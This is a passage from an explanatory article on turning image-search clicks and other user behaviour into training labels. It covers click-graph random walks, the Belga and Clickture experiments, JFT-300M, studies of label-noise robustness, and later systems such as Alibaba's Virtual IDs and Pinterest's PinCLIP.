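The team scored each ranking with a measure known as normalised discounted cumulative gain, or NDCG. Each image earns G points for its grade. A perfect image earns 10 points, an excellent one 7, a good one 3 and a fair one half a point, while a bad one earns nothing. Points count for less further down the list:

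DCG = Σ Gᵢ / log₂(i + 1),

where i is the image's position. Dividing by the score of the best possible order gives a number between 0 and 1. If a ranking puts a good image first and an excellent one second, its score is 3 + 7/1.58, or about 7.4. The reverse order would score about 8.9, so the NDCG is 0.83.

| Information used to rank the images | First result | Top five | Top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
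| Text and web pages only | 0.661 | 0.668 | 0.721 |
| The same, plus clicks | 0.735 | 0.738 | 0.775 |
| Plus clicks and hovers | 0.752 | 0.746 | 0.778 |
| Plus clicks and converted hovers | 0.748 | 0.745 | 0.778 |
| Plus clicks and dwell time | 0.745 | 0.746 | 0.779 |
| Plus clicks and visits to source pages | 0.740 | 0.747 | 0.779 |
| Plus clicks and all the new measures, in their widest form | 0.755 | 0.754 | 0.790 |

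Adding clicks raised the score for the first result by 11%. The new measures together raised it by a further 2.7%, and raised the score for the top five results by 2.2%. So most of the improvement from user behavior came from clicks. Hovers could partly replace clicks. With hovers and no clicks, the score for the first result was 0.709.

The most useful dwell-time measures were relative, such as whether someone looked at a picture for longer than the median in that session. Some people look at everything slowly, so five seconds may indicate interest from one person but not another.

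In their widest form, the measures also covered how users behaved towards other images on the same source page, and towards the image itself across all queries. These helped the ranking but would make poor labels. Interest in one picture on a page is some reason to show another from the same page, but it is weak evidence that both show a windmill. A picture that people click whatever they searched for is probably attractive, but we can't tell from those clicks what is in it.

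Part of the gain came from putting better-looking pictures first. When the team ignored quality and scored relevance alone, the new measures improved on clicks by about 1.5%. These measures were also missing for most images. The team required at least 20 viewings before calculating a rate, so only 25% of the judged query-image pairs had a click rate and 6% had a dwell time. Fewer than 3% had any recorded visit to the source page.

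### Why the error rate varies

The 75% precision depends on who judged the images. Craswell and Szummer were strict because they wanted to build a precise search engine, and they rejected about 67 of the 263 clicked images. If a more lenient judge had accepted 13 of those rejected images, precision would have been close to 80%.

The quality of the search results matters even if people always choose equally carefully. Let π be the share of relevant images among those a person examines, and let ε₊ and ε₋ again be the chances that she clicks a relevant and an irrelevant one. Then

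share of clicks that are right = π ε₊ / (π ε₊ + (1 − π) ε₋).

With the earlier values of 60% for ε₊ and 10% for ε₋, 96% of the clicks will be right if 80% of the images are relevant. The figure falls to 79% if 39% are relevant, the average precision that Schroff and colleagues measured in their Google downloads, and to 40% if only 10% are relevant. The drop may be steeper in practice, because people faced with poor results tend to settle for worse ones, as the eye-tracking studies of web search found.

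Craswell and Szummer gave rare searches the same weight as common ones, so their figure does not describe the typical search. Weighting the sample by traffic could have raised or lowered it. *Are clickthrough data reliable as image annotations?* (2009) compared click labels with manual ones and found that, for some concepts, up to 90% of the automatically labelled images were correct. Sorting the concepts into categories did not help predict which ones would have accurate labels. Anyone who wants the error rate for a particular label therefore has to check some of its pictures by hand.

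## Turning click logs into training labels

A query often has too few clicked images to train a classifier, a program that decides whether a picture shows a given thing. So researchers tried to spread clicks to images that nobody had clicked for that query, and then to train classifiers on the enlarged sets.

### The click graph

Craswell and Szummer treated their log as a click graph, a network that links each query to the images people clicked for it. Each link records the number of clicks. The graph contains nothing about what the images look like or what the queries mean, so two queries are close together only if people clicked the same images for both.

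Suppose a log contains these clicks:

| | Image A | Image B | Image C |
|---|---|---|---|
| "panda" | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| "giant panda" | 0 | 6 | 4 |

Nobody who typed "panda" clicked image C, but some of them clicked image B, and people who typed a second query clicked both images. Because the two queries share clicks on B, they probably mean much the same thing, so C is probably a panda too.

A random walk puts numbers on this reasoning. An imaginary walker moves along the links, choosing each one in proportion to its clicks. If Nⱼₖ is the number of clicks joining j and k, the probability of moving from j to k is

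P(j → k) = Nⱼₖ / Σᵢ Nⱼᵢ.

The walk goes from "panda" to A with probability 0.8 and to B with probability 0.2. B has a total of eight clicks, and the walk goes from there to "panda" with probability 0.25 and to "giant panda" with probability 0.75. It can go only to "panda" from A and only to "giant panda" from C.

Craswell and Szummer used this as a rough model of how people choose their search terms. Someone has an image in mind and thinks of a query for it. The query may remind her of another image, which suggests another query, and so on until she types the query she has reached. They did not study whether real people think this way. Under this model, the search engine's task is to work out which image she probably started from, given the query she typed.

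This is a backward walk. If every starting point is equally likely, Bayes' rule makes the probability that she started at an image proportional to the chance that a walk from that image reaches the query in the chosen number of steps. For "panda" and three steps, the chances are:

- From A, she must go to "panda" first. She then returns by way of A or B, with probability 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85.
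- From B, she can go to "panda" and return there as before, or go to "giant panda", back to B and on to "panda". The total is 0.25 × 0.85 + 0.75 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.325.
- From C, the only route is through "giant panda" and B, with probability 1 × 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15.

These add up to 1.325. Dividing each by that total gives about 0.64 for A, 0.25 for B and 0.11 for C. A one-step walk would have given 0.8, 0.2 and zero, so the two extra steps link C to a query for which nobody clicked it.

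A forward walk starts at "panda" instead and gives the probability of ending at each image. After three steps, these probabilities are 0.68 for A, 0.26 for B and 0.06 for C. C does better in the backward walk because all four of its clicks come from a closely related query, and the small number doesn't matter. A forward walk is more likely to end at images with many clicks. If it is long enough, it ends at popular images whatever the query was, while a very long backward walk makes every starting point equally likely.

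Craswell and Szummer also let the walker stay in place at each step with probability s, and they multiply the probabilities of moving by (1 − s). With s at 0.9, a walk of 101 steps contains about ten moves on average. Without these self-transitions, all 101 steps are moves, which can take the walker far from the query.

### How a mistaken click spreads

Now suppose that one person who typed "panda" clicked image D, which shows a raccoon. D also has four clicks for "raccoon", and another raccoon picture, E, has six. The same three-step calculation now gives:

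| Image | Clicks for "panda" | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A (panda) | 8 | 0.51 |
| B (panda) | 2 | 0.20 |
| D (raccoon) | 1 | 0.14 |
| C (panda) | 0 | 0.10 |
| E (raccoon) | 0 | 0.05 |

Because of one mistaken click, a raccoon ranks above a real panda and a second raccoon is linked to "panda". Together, the two raccoons have 19% of the probability. The walk reaches E the same way it reached C, through an image that has clicks for two queries, and nothing in the graph marks one of those links as a mistake.

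A bigger graph gives some protection against stray clicks. Pictures of pandas tend to share several queries, and each adds another path back to "panda". A stray click usually adds only a few paths. The walk adds up the probabilities of all the paths, so in Craswell and Szummer's illustration an image with seven three-step paths to "panda" outranks one at the same distance with fewer. Craswell and Szummer also tried a made-up graph of two clusters joined by a single stray link. A one-step walk rated an image across that link as highly as one in the query's own cluster, but a medium-length walk favoured the image in the query's cluster.

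This helps with isolated mistakes. But if many people searching for different animals click the same cute but irrelevant picture, their clicks create many paths to it, and the walk counts those paths as good evidence.

### What the longer walks found

Craswell and Szummer compared the methods on their 45 test queries by counting how many of the top 20 images were relevant.

| Method | Relevant share of top 20 |
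|---|---|
| One step, forward or backward | 21.8% |
| Nearest images first, with ties in random order | 33.9% |
| 11 steps forward, no self-transitions | 43.8% |
| 11 steps backward, no self-transitions | 48.2% |
| 101 steps forward, no self-transitions | 26.3% |
| 101 steps backward, no self-transitions | 33.1% |
| 101 steps forward, s = 0.9 | 44.2% |
| 101 steps backward, s = 0.9 | 48.7% |

The best walk put nearly ten relevant images in the top 20, compared with about four for the one-step walk, which can return only clicked images. The backward walk did better than the forward walk in each of these pairs. The difference between the two best methods in the table is too small to be meaningful with 45 queries. Click counts were useful but not essential. Precision fell by 5–10% when Craswell and Szummer ignored the counts and gave every link from a query or image the same probability.

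The one-step walk did badly because it found fewer than six images per query on average, and every empty place in the top 20 counted as a miss. Three-quarters of the images it found were relevant. The longer walks found many more relevant images, but these filled only about half of their top 20 places. A person searching can skip the bad results, but a training program would use them as examples of what the person searched for.

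Images seven or more links from the query were mostly irrelevant. The 101-step backward walk without self-transitions ranged furthest. Of the images it returned, 12 of 59 were relevant at distance nine, two of ten at distance eleven, and none of four at distance thirteen. Anyone using the walk to make labels would therefore want to exclude images beyond some distance or give them less weight.

The walk can also start from an image and find queries that describe it. For the boxer puppy picture, which had clicks for only one query, the best walk suggested ten queries, including "boxer pups" and "baby boxer". All ten described both the breed and the age. Taking the nearest queries instead gave "boxer", which omits the age, and "puppies for sale", which omits the breed. This is a single example, and Craswell and Szummer did not measure how accurate such descriptions were in general.

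*Behavioral Classification on the Click Graph* (Szummer and Craswell, 2008) used a backward walk on a click graph to spread labels from some web pages to others. It started with 1,000 pages that people had labelled as suitable or unsuitable for children. The graph came from image searches, with each clicked image standing for the page it was on. On 5,000 test pages, split evenly between the two kinds, copying the label of the nearest labelled page was right 73.9% of the time. The walk was right 78.7% of the time, and a version that first estimated labels for the whole graph was right 80.2%. These pages had been difficult for a text-based classifier, so one error in five is a decent result. The clicks were used only to spread labels that people had assigned.

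### Training classifiers on a news archive

In *Image annotation using clickthrough data*, Tsikrika, Diou and colleagues (2009) used clicks to choose the training examples. Their collection was 97,628 photographs from Belga, a Belgian news agency whose clients are mainly journalists. The agency supplied 101 days of search logs from June to October 2007, in which people clicked 35,894 of the photographs for 9,605 different queries. More than 60% of the photographs had no clicks.

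The team chose 25 concepts for classifiers to recognise, such as "flood", "tennis" and "sky". They chose them partly because the logs contained suitable clicks, so the results may be better than for concepts picked at random. Each concept had a short name, and most had a few related keywords, such as "rain" and "river" for "flood".

The simplest way to find examples of a concept was to take the images people had clicked for a query identical to its name. This misses a lot. As Tsikrika and colleagues explain in their longer account, a photograph with clicks for "tall building" would not count as an example of "building". They therefore tried looser rules:

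- *All the words in the name.* An image qualifies if every word of the concept's name appears somewhere in the queries people clicked it for.
- *Some of the words.* One word is enough, so an image with clicks for "rally" qualifies for "rally motorsport". A picture of a political rally could get in this way.
- *Keywords and word endings.* The related keywords count as well, or the program ignores endings, so that "floods" matches "flood".
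- *Shared clicks.* The program starts with the exact matches, finds every other query that people clicked those images for, and adds all the images they clicked for those queries. If one image has clicks for both "fire" and "flames", every image with clicks for "flames" becomes an example of fire.

The rules based on words came from a standard method of text search. It joins an image's queries into one short text, calculates the share of that text made up by each word in the concept's name, and multiplies those shares. If the queries are "tall building" and "brussels skyline", the concept "building" scores 0.25 because it is one word of four. A missing word makes the product zero, so the looser versions mix in each word's frequency across the collection. The team used every image with a score above zero as a positive example, without removing doubtful ones, so it made no difference how far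 above zero an image scored.

They chose the negative examples at random from the rest of the collection. For N positive examples, they used 1,000 − N or N negatives, whichever was larger, so 200 positives needed 800 negatives and 600 needed 600. If 1% of the photographs show a flood, roughly 1% of the random negatives for "flood" will be wrong, or fewer if some of the flood photographs are already in the positive set. The method is less safe for common subjects. Belga had classified 38.8% of the photographs as sport, so a random negative for "athlete" could easily show an athlete.

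### Agreement with manual labels

Belga's staff had labelled about 1,000 photographs for each concept by hand. The team checked the click labels against these manual labels where the two sets overlapped, but the median overlap was only 14 images.

Agreement ranged from 0% to 100%. It was above 70% for about half the concepts, but for "fire", "building", "sky" and several others, about half or more of the click labels were wrong. Many of the extreme figures mean little because they are based on very few examples. "War" scored 100% on two or three images, and "meadow" scored 0% when the staff had found only one meadow in the whole manual set.

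Each cell in this table gives the share of click labels that matched the staff's labels and the number of images checked. The shares are more informative for concepts with more images. The Red Devils are Belgium's national football team, and Anderlecht and Club Brugge are football clubs.

| Concept | Exact query | All words in name | Some words, plus keywords and endings | Shared clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
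| Red Devils | 98% of 94 | 98% of 120 | 94% of 161 | 88% of 257 |
| Club Brugge | 96% of 55 | 95% of 74 | 91% of 161 | 80% of 252 |
| Flood | 95% of 39 | 89% of 64 | 91% of 119 | 90% of 93 |
| Volleyball | 89% of 28 | 78% of 76 | 75% of 79 | 67% of 141 |
| Anderlecht | 68% of 289 | 68% of 309 | 63% of 343 | 61% of 399 |
| Soccer | 24% of 21 | 57% of 42 | 57% of 44 | 67% of 167 |

Looser rules usually found more images but mislabeled more of them. Soccer was an exception because the few images people had clicked after searching for exactly "soccer" were mostly wrong, and the looser rules added better ones.

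### Four experiments

Tsikrika and colleagues then trained a support vector machine for each concept, using the method that Joachims had adapted for ranking search results. Each machine could use either a visual description of a photograph or a text description. The visual description was a list of 120 numbers comparing parts of the picture with reference images. The text description was a count of the words in the caption, which Belga's archivists had written.

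The first experiment trained classifiers on click labels and visual features alone, then tested them on the manually labelled photographs. The measure was average precision, which is higher when correct images rank nearer the top. About 34% of the volleyball test set showed volleyball, so a random order would score about 0.34. The classifier trained on labels from exact matching scored 0.556, and the one trained on labels from matching all the words in the name scored 0.568. For most concepts the classifiers did considerably better than chance, so the click labels contained information a classifier could learn from.

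The other three experiments used a common test set of 56,605 photographs, none of which had appeared in any training set. The team trained on click labels in the second experiment, on click and manual labels together in the third, and on manual labels alone in the fourth. They then checked the first 200 photographs in each ranking by eye. Some of the results with visual features were:

| Concept | Clicks only | Clicks and manual | Manual only |
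|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer | 54.5% | 66.5% | 13.0% |
| Sky | 39.5% | 61.5% | 55.0% |
| Tennis | 11.5% | 49.0% | 47.0% |
| Athlete | 60.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Meadow | 9.5% | 8.0% | 0.0% |

With visual features, click labels alone did worse on average than manual labels, and the two together did best. The best combined set for each concept beat the manual set on 19 of the 25 concepts, tied on four and lost on two. This count somewhat overstates the benefit of adding clicks, because the best of several matching rules was chosen for each concept after the results were known, while there was only one manual set. But the average improved with every matching rule, which is less likely to be due to chance.

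Combining click and manual labels helped partly because the clicks supplied positive examples where the staff had found few. The staff had found only one meadow and about nine farms among roughly 1,000 labels for each concept. The manual labels also limited the damage from bad clicks, since the team used the manual label whenever an image had both.

Clicks may not account for all of the improvement, however. The combined sets also contained the random negatives, which the manual sets did not. Soccer already had more than 400 positive examples in its manual set, so a shortage of positives can't explain why its score rose from 13% to 66.5%. The classifier may have improved because it was trained on more of the archive's ordinary non-soccer photographs. Adding random negatives to the manual labels without any clicks would have tested this, but the team did not include that comparison.

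More surprisingly, when classifiers were trained on captions, the stricter kinds of click label alone did better on average than manual labels or the two combined. For the Red Devils, the best click-only classifier scored 82.5% and the manual one 66.5%. "War" was an exception, with 6% for clicks and 74.5% for manual labels. Click labels probably did well partly because people had found the photographs through their captions. A classifier trained on captions can learn which words brought up the photographs people clicked, and those words are usually accurate when the captions are professionally written.

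### Why shared clicks did worse

In the first experiment, the shared-clicks rule scored 0.454 for volleyball, well below the 0.568 from matching words. It did worse for most concepts, though it narrowly came first for Formula One. Tsikrika and colleagues attributed its weaker results to the noise it introduced.

Exact matching found 28 volleyball images that the team could check, of which 25 were right. The shared-clicks rule kept those and added 113 more, of which only 70 were right. For Anderlecht, it added 110 images, of which 49 were right. A volleyball photograph may also have clicks for "beach", and the rule then adds every photograph that people clicked for "beach", even if it does not show volleyball. Matching on the concept's name avoids this mistake because the image's own queries must contain "volleyball". Accepting any keyword does not avoid it, because the team's keywords for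 volleyball included "beach".

The rule was much cruder than Craswell and Szummer's walk. It ignored how many clicks a link had and how many paths led to an image, and it treated every image it reached like an exact match. The walk would have ranked the beach pictures lower, and a cut-off could have removed many of them. Tsikrika and colleagues mention weighted links and random walks as alternatives but did not test them, so their result is evidence against careless spreading but doesn't show how well the walk would have done.

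### From journalists to ordinary users

Tsikrika and colleagues expected Belga's logs to be less noisy than those of a web search engine, because journalists looking for a picture to publish have good reason to click carefully, and Belga's archivists had written captions that helped them find one. They wrote that it was an open question whether their results would carry over to the general public.

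*Building concept detectors using noisy clickthrough data* summarises later work from the same group, which tried the approach on clicks from Bing. The researchers weighted each image by how well its queries matched the concept, counting a query once for every click. An image that people had clicked 50 times for "windmill" and once for "lighthouse" would have a high weight as a windmill and a low one as a lighthouse. During training, mistakes on images with low weights counted less.

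They tested this on 40 concepts, ranking 500,000 images for each and judging the top 100 by hand. The average NDCG, the measure of ranking quality that O'Hare and colleagues used, was 0.118 for an ordinary support vector machine and 0.260 for the best weighted one. Discarding the most doubtful images improved the ordinary version until it removed too many good examples, but the ordinary version never matched the weighted one trained on all the images. Clicks from ordinary users can therefore train a classifier too, although 0.260 is far below the maximum of 1.

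### Predicting clicks for images nobody has clicked

Jain and Varma (2011), in *Learning to re-rank*, assumed that most of the images people click for a query are relevant to it. They compared the images themselves to try to predict how many clicks each of the other results would get, then moved the images with high predictions up the list.

Varma and Jain had doubts about expert labels as well as about clicks. Microsoft's patent application for the method, *Providing Search Results in Response to a Search Query*, gives the example of "night train". An expert might mark a picture of a motorcycle as irrelevant, although most people who type those words may be looking for a Harley-Davidson model of that name. Clicks for the query would reveal this.

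The prediction uses a technique called Gaussian process regression. It describes each result by a list of features f, such as colours and edges in the picture or words on the page, and measures the similarity of two results as

k(f, f′) = exp(−γ |f − f′|²).

This is 1 if the features are identical and falls towards zero as they differ, with γ setting how quickly. If F stands for the features of the images that people have clicked and y for their click counts, the prediction for a new image is

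ŷ(f) = k(f, F) [k(F, F) + σ²I]⁻¹ y.

Suppose people have clicked two images that look nothing like each other, one 100 times and the other 20 times. A new image has a similarity of 0.5 to the first and 0.1 to the second. If σ² is zero, the predicted number of clicks is 0.5 × 100 + 0.1 × 20 = 52. A larger σ² means the recorded counts are assumed to be less reliable, which lowers the prediction, to about 42 if σ² is 0.25. The matrix in square brackets also prevents double counting. If two clicked images are near-copies with 100 clicks each, a new image half as similar to both gets a prediction of about 50 rather than 100.

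A typical query had only about 20 to 100 clicked images, while each image had several thousand features. With so few examples, a program can easily find patterns that are only coincidences, so the method first compresses the features into a much shorter list. It then makes one prediction from the text features and another from the visual ones, and adds them to the search engine's original score:

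new score = a₁ × original score + a₂ × text prediction + a₃ × visual prediction.

One version in the patent application sets these weights at 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the original ranking still counts most. Jain and Varma reported that the method significantly improved Bing's results on a wide range of "tail" queries, which are rare and have little click data.

The patent application gives two reasons for not ranking images by their recorded clicks. The first is that prominent results get more clicks, which keeps them on top. Predicted clicks give a good new image a chance to rank highly if it resembles pictures people have already clicked. The second is that pictures of attractive or famous people get clicks even when they are unrelated to the query. Prediction helps less with this problem. One such picture may be an outlier among the clicked images, but if several look alike, the method will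 predict more clicks for similar pictures.

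## Very large image datasets built partly from user behaviour

The researchers who trained classifiers on the Belga archive had about 36,000 clicked photographs. Clickture, a click dataset Microsoft released in 2013, has 40 million images. It came from one year of logs from Microsoft's image search engine, Bing (Hua, Yang and colleagues, *Clickage*, 2013). It contains 212.3 million triples of image, query and click count. There are 73.6 million different queries, so the average query has only about three images.

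Hua and colleagues at Microsoft saw the range of queries as Clickture's main advantage. They compared it with ImageNet, whose labels came from crowdworkers and were 99.7% correct on average but covered only 0.01% of the queries in Clickture. That comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because people type many versions of the same request, such as "cat picture" and "image of cat". But people also search for many things that no list of categories includes. Hua and colleagues considered Clickture's labels less accurate than manual ones but more accurate than the tags people add to their own photographs on Flickr.

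### Click counts as confidence

Hua and colleagues treated an image's click count for a query as a measure of confidence in the label. This raises the question of whether to discard images with a single click.

They tested this on 6,891 queries that each had at least 100 clicked images in a smaller version of the dataset. For each query they trained classifiers with five algorithms, first using every clicked image as a positive example and then using only those with two or more clicks. Keeping the single-click images almost always gave better results, so having more examples helped more than having more accurate labels.

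However, Hua and colleagues tested these classifiers on other clicked images, so a classifier that had learned the searchers' mistakes could still do well. When they took 100 classifiers with accuracies above 90% and tested them on 5,000 images from a search engine's results, accuracy was 84%.

Click counts improved ranking in a test on 100 queries with human relevance judgements. Hua and colleagues first treated all clicked images as equally relevant, then graded them, with more than three clicks counting as excellent, three as good and fewer as average. Grading raised the discounted cumulative gain, scaled so that 25 excellent results would score 1, from 0.474 to 0.483 with the smaller dataset and from 0.482 to 0.493 with the full one. (The paper gives the two datasets in the opposite order at one point, but its later comparison implies the order used here.) The improvement is small, but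 it suggests that it is better to give weak labels a low weight than to discard them.

The classifiers learned little from some queries. Even with the best algorithm, accuracy was below 61% for "crazy", "fun" and "cool stuff". People may well have clicked pictures they found crazy, but those pictures had no visible feature in common.

Hua and colleagues also used click counts to pass queries between images that looked alike. If dᵢ is the visual distance from a picture to its neighbour i, and Cᵢ is the neighbour's click count for a query, the query's weight for the picture is

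w = Σ Cᵢ · e^(−αdᵢ).

The constant α sets how quickly a neighbour's influence fades with distance, and the sum includes the picture itself at distance zero. With α at 1, a neighbour at distance 0.5 with ten clicks for "spaniel" adds about 6.1 to the weight of "spaniel", while one at distance 2 with 25 clicks for "puppies" adds about 3.4 to the weight of "puppies". The team capped counts at 25 so that a few very popular images could not dominate.

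On average, only 1.18 of the five queries borrowed for each picture were strongly related to it. A picture of a shoe was given "music" and "notes" because some drawings of musical notes had a similar shape. The weights worked better when the team used them to search for similar pictures, raising the share of relevant images in the top 20 by more than 21 percentage points over visual features alone.

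### The MSR-Bing challenge

Microsoft also ran a public competition based on the smaller version of Clickture, which has one million images and 11.7 million queries. Teams built programs that scored how well a query described an image. They trained these programs on clicks, but Microsoft tested them against human judgements of 50 images for each of 1,000 queries.

According to Microsoft's *Overview of MSR-Bing Image Retrieval Challenge* (2013), only 21 of the 39 valid entries beat random guessing. The winner, from National Taiwan University, scored 0.538 on the measure Hua and colleagues used. One approach was to find training images that resembled the test image, then compare the test query with the queries that had led people to click those images.

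The task was difficult partly because many test queries were probably missing from the training data. Microsoft built a development set of about 1,000 queries to resemble the test set, and Hua and colleagues found that only 352 of them occurred in the smaller dataset and 546 in the full one. A program had to generalise from other queries to handle the rest.

Pan, Yao and colleagues, in *Click-through-based Cross-view Learning for Image Search*, converted queries and images into short lists of numbers that a program could compare directly. Training on clicks brought the list for a query close to the lists for its clicked images. On a large click dataset, the method improved relevance by 4.0% over one based on support vector machines.

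Microsoft has since withdrawn the dataset "to conform with relevant policies on user data retention", according to its *Clickture* page (2014). The triples did not record who had clicked, but they included queries that people had not typed for publication.

### JFT-300M

Google built a larger dataset, JFT-300M, in which user behaviour was one of several sources of labels. *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era* (Sun, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2017) reports that it has 300 million images with 375 million labels from 18,291 categories. An algorithm started with more than a billion image-label pairs and tried to keep the accurate ones. It used a mixture of web signals, links between pages and user feedback.

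Sun and colleagues do not say what share of the labels came from clicks or what kinds of user feedback the algorithm used. The results for JFT-300M are therefore evidence about noisy labels, but not about click labels specifically.

About 20% of the labels in JFT-300M were wrong. Some tortoiseshell glasses, for example, were labelled "tortoise". The rate of missing labels is unknown because nobody had labelled the images exhaustively, but it was probably high. JFT-300M averages 1.26 labels per image, while a separate set of 14,000 images that Google had labelled thoroughly averages about 37. During training, the team assumed that a category was absent from an image if its label was missing, a mistake that is also easy to make with sparse click data. They reduced the problem by adding broader categories automatically, so that an image labelled "apple" also counted as "fruit".

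The team pretrained a neural network on JFT-300M's noisy labels, then continued training it on a smaller, carefully labelled dataset for a particular task. The table compares this with pretraining on ImageNet's roughly one million images. Higher scores are better, and each row uses the standard measure for its task.

| Task | ImageNet | JFT-300M | ImageNet, then JFT-300M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects (COCO) | 34.3 | 36.7 | 37.4 |
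| Finding objects (PASCAL VOC) | 76.3 | 81.4 | 81.3 |
| Outlining objects | 73.6 | 75.3 | 76.5 |
| Locating body joints | 62.4 | 64.8 | 64.4 |

Pretraining on JFT-300M also raised accuracy on ImageNet from 77.5% to 79.2%. To test the effect of dataset size, Sun and colleagues repeated the pretraining with random samples of 10, 30 and 100 million images. Performance grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of images, so each doubling of the data helped by about the same amount. Larger networks gained more from the data. The number of categories made little difference. With 30 million images, the COCO score was 31.2 using 941 categories and 31.9 using all of them.

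Sun and colleagues concluded that scale can "overpower noise in the label space", but they did not measure how much the noise reduced performance because they had no version of JFT-300M with the errors corrected. An earlier study had seen performance level off at 100 million Flickr images. Sun and colleagues suggested that their results differed partly because user feedback had made their labels cleaner. They also credited more varied pictures and larger networks, and they did not test the effect of removing the feedback.

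### Why some errors cancel and others do not

Suppose five people judge whether a picture shows a windmill, and each is wrong 25% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least three of them make a mistake on the same picture. The probability of that is

10 × 0.25³ × 0.75² + 5 × 0.25⁴ × 0.75 + 0.25⁵ ≈ 0.10.

The majority therefore errs about 10% of the time. But if all five err together, perhaps because a distant lighthouse looks like a windmill, the majority still errs 25% of the time. With 25 judges, the majority's error rate falls below 1% if their errors are independent but stays at 25% if they all err together.

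Training a neural network averages over labels in a similar way. Each example shifts the network's predictions slightly toward its label. When wrong labels are random, their shifts go in many directions and roughly cancel, while the shifts from correct labels add up.

In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) tested how much label noise a network can tolerate. They kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added increasing numbers of images with random labels. With ten possible labels and 100 random labels for every correct one, an average of 11 labels in 101 are right, because some of the random ones are right by chance. Each of the nine wrong options averages 10 in 101. That difference of one label in 101 was enough for a network to reach 91% accuracy on handwritten digits.

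The networks tolerated less noise on harder tasks. On small photographs in ten categories, accuracy was 85% with ten random labels for each correct one. On ImageNet, with five random labels for each correct one, the network's top five guesses included the right answer 70% of the time. Larger networks generally tolerated more noise. The simplest network was only 40% accurate on the digits at the highest noise level.

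Rolnick and colleagues then made the noise less random. They gave each digit 20 noisy labels for every correct one, but made some wrong labels more common than others. For example, a 4 might get the label 9 more often than 1. Accuracy changed little until the most common wrong label was nearly as frequent as the right one, and then it dropped.

This is encouraging for click labels, but the experiment did not include errors that depend on the picture. A 4 that looked like a 9 was no more likely to get a wrong label than any other 4. Click errors often depend on the picture, as with the distant lighthouse. If most such pictures are labelled "windmill", a network can learn to repeat the mistake. Chatbot ratings can also contain shared errors, if many users approve of the same wrong answer.

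The experiment also kept the number of correct labels constant, so adding noise never removed any. Even so, noisier data required more correct labels. Reaching 90% accuracy on the digits took about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each, and about 10,000 when there were 50. Rolnick and colleagues add that clean labels always did better than the same number of noisy ones, and that testing still requires labels checked by experts.

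A proof by Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) supports the distinction. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, they showed that, with enough data, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy if fewer than (K − 1)/K of the labels are wrong, where K is the number of categories. For ten categories the limit is 90%, just above the 89% in the hardest digit test. But the proof holds only if the errors are spread evenly over the wrong categories. They expect noise-correcting methods to help with other kinds of noise.

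Some of the errors in JFT-300M were probably systematic, because an algorithm that relies on nearby words could make the tortoiseshell mistake repeatedly. Such errors do less harm when the dataset is used for pretraining, since a second round of training on clean labels can overwrite what the network learned from the wrong ones. A search engine that used the noisy labels directly would not get this correction.

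### Categories made from shared clicks

Clicks can also define the categories. Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Virtual ID Discovery from E-commerce Media at Alibaba*, did this for Pailitao, an app in which shoppers photograph a product to find it for sale. It had more than 20 million daily users in 2018. The method has four steps:

1. Link two product images if people clicked both in the results of the same search.
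2. Take many short random walks along the links, and give each image a list of numbers so that images close together on the walks have similar lists.
3. Group images with similar lists into clusters. Each cluster's number is its "Virtual ID".
4. Train a neural network to predict the Virtual ID from the picture alone.

In one experiment the team sorted 50 million images into half a million clusters, an average of 100 images each. The clusters have no names, but shoppers don't need names to search with a photograph. The second step resembles the click-graph walks that Craswell and Szummer used, but a network trained on the clusters can also handle pictures that nobody has clicked.

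Zhang and colleagues removed unclicked images from the negative examples if they closely resembled the query or a clicked result. A shopper might click one of two identical shirts and ignore the other, and treating the ignored shirt as a wrong answer would teach the network that the two are different. The team also used shoppers' corrections as labels. If the app guessed that a photograph showed a bag and the shopper switched to shoes, "bag" became a negative label and "shoes" a positive one.

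They tested the system on 200,000 shoppers' photographs for which they had the correct categories and products. It chose the right one of 14 broad categories 82.3% of the time, compared with 72.9% for the existing system, which had learned its categories from human labels. The improvement in finding the exact product was smaller, with recall for the first result rising from 59.1% to 61.2%. In a live trial, clicks rose by an average of 5.86%, and the value of sales rose by 7.23% according to the paper's table or 8.43% according to its text.

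Zhang and colleagues describe the method as needing no human annotation. That is true of the Virtual IDs, but the system also used Alibaba's existing product categories and a filter that relied partly on features learned from ImageNet.

### From clicks to captions

In 2021 OpenAI's CLIP and Google's ALIGN used another cheap source of labels, the text that accompanied pictures on the web. Like Pan and colleagues' earlier system, they converted words and pictures into lists of numbers that a program could compare, but they learned from captions instead of clicked queries.

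The method is called contrastive learning. Training raises the similarity between a picture and its own caption and lowers its similarity to other pictures' captions. Beal, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PinCLIP*, use a later version in which each picture-caption pair has the loss

log(1 + e^(−zs)),

where s is a score that rises with their similarity, and z is 1 if they belong together and −1 if they don't. With s at 3, the loss is about 0.05 for a true pair and 3.05 for a false one. Training therefore changes the network much more in response to the false pair. Afterwards, a program can look for windmills by comparing pictures with the word "windmill", even if nobody made a windmill category.

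Captions are easier to obtain than clicks because anyone can collect them from public web pages, while only the company that runs a search engine has its click log. Microsoft once let outside researchers download a sample of its log, called Clickture, but later withdrew it.

Captions can be as unreliable as the nearby text that early image search depended on. On Pinterest, where people save pictures to themed boards, Beal and colleagues found that the title or description was missing, noisy or irrelevant for about 30% of pictures. They used CLIP to discard pairs in which the text and picture didn't seem to match, and used other models to write captions for some pictures.

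### Behavioural labels in 2026

Companies still train visual search on user behaviour. Beal and colleagues at Pinterest trained PinCLIP on about 890 million pictures. When someone searches Pinterest and saves a picture from the results, the query becomes a keyword for that picture. The keyword is much like a click label, although saving a picture probably takes more thought than clicking it.

Pinterest also trains on the boards where people save pictures. Beal and colleagues ran random walks over a network linking pictures to boards, and used them to choose about 2.4 billion pairs of related pictures. They then trained PinCLIP to give the two pictures in each pair similar lists of numbers. Two pictures on a board called "kitchen ideas" may show different objects, so these pairs are better evidence that pictures share a theme than that they show the same object.

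PinCLIP did 20% better than strong existing models at finding related pictures and text. In live tests, people saved up to 15% more newly added pictures. These results don't isolate the effect of user behaviour, because PinCLIP also had a new design and trained on Pinterest's own pictures.

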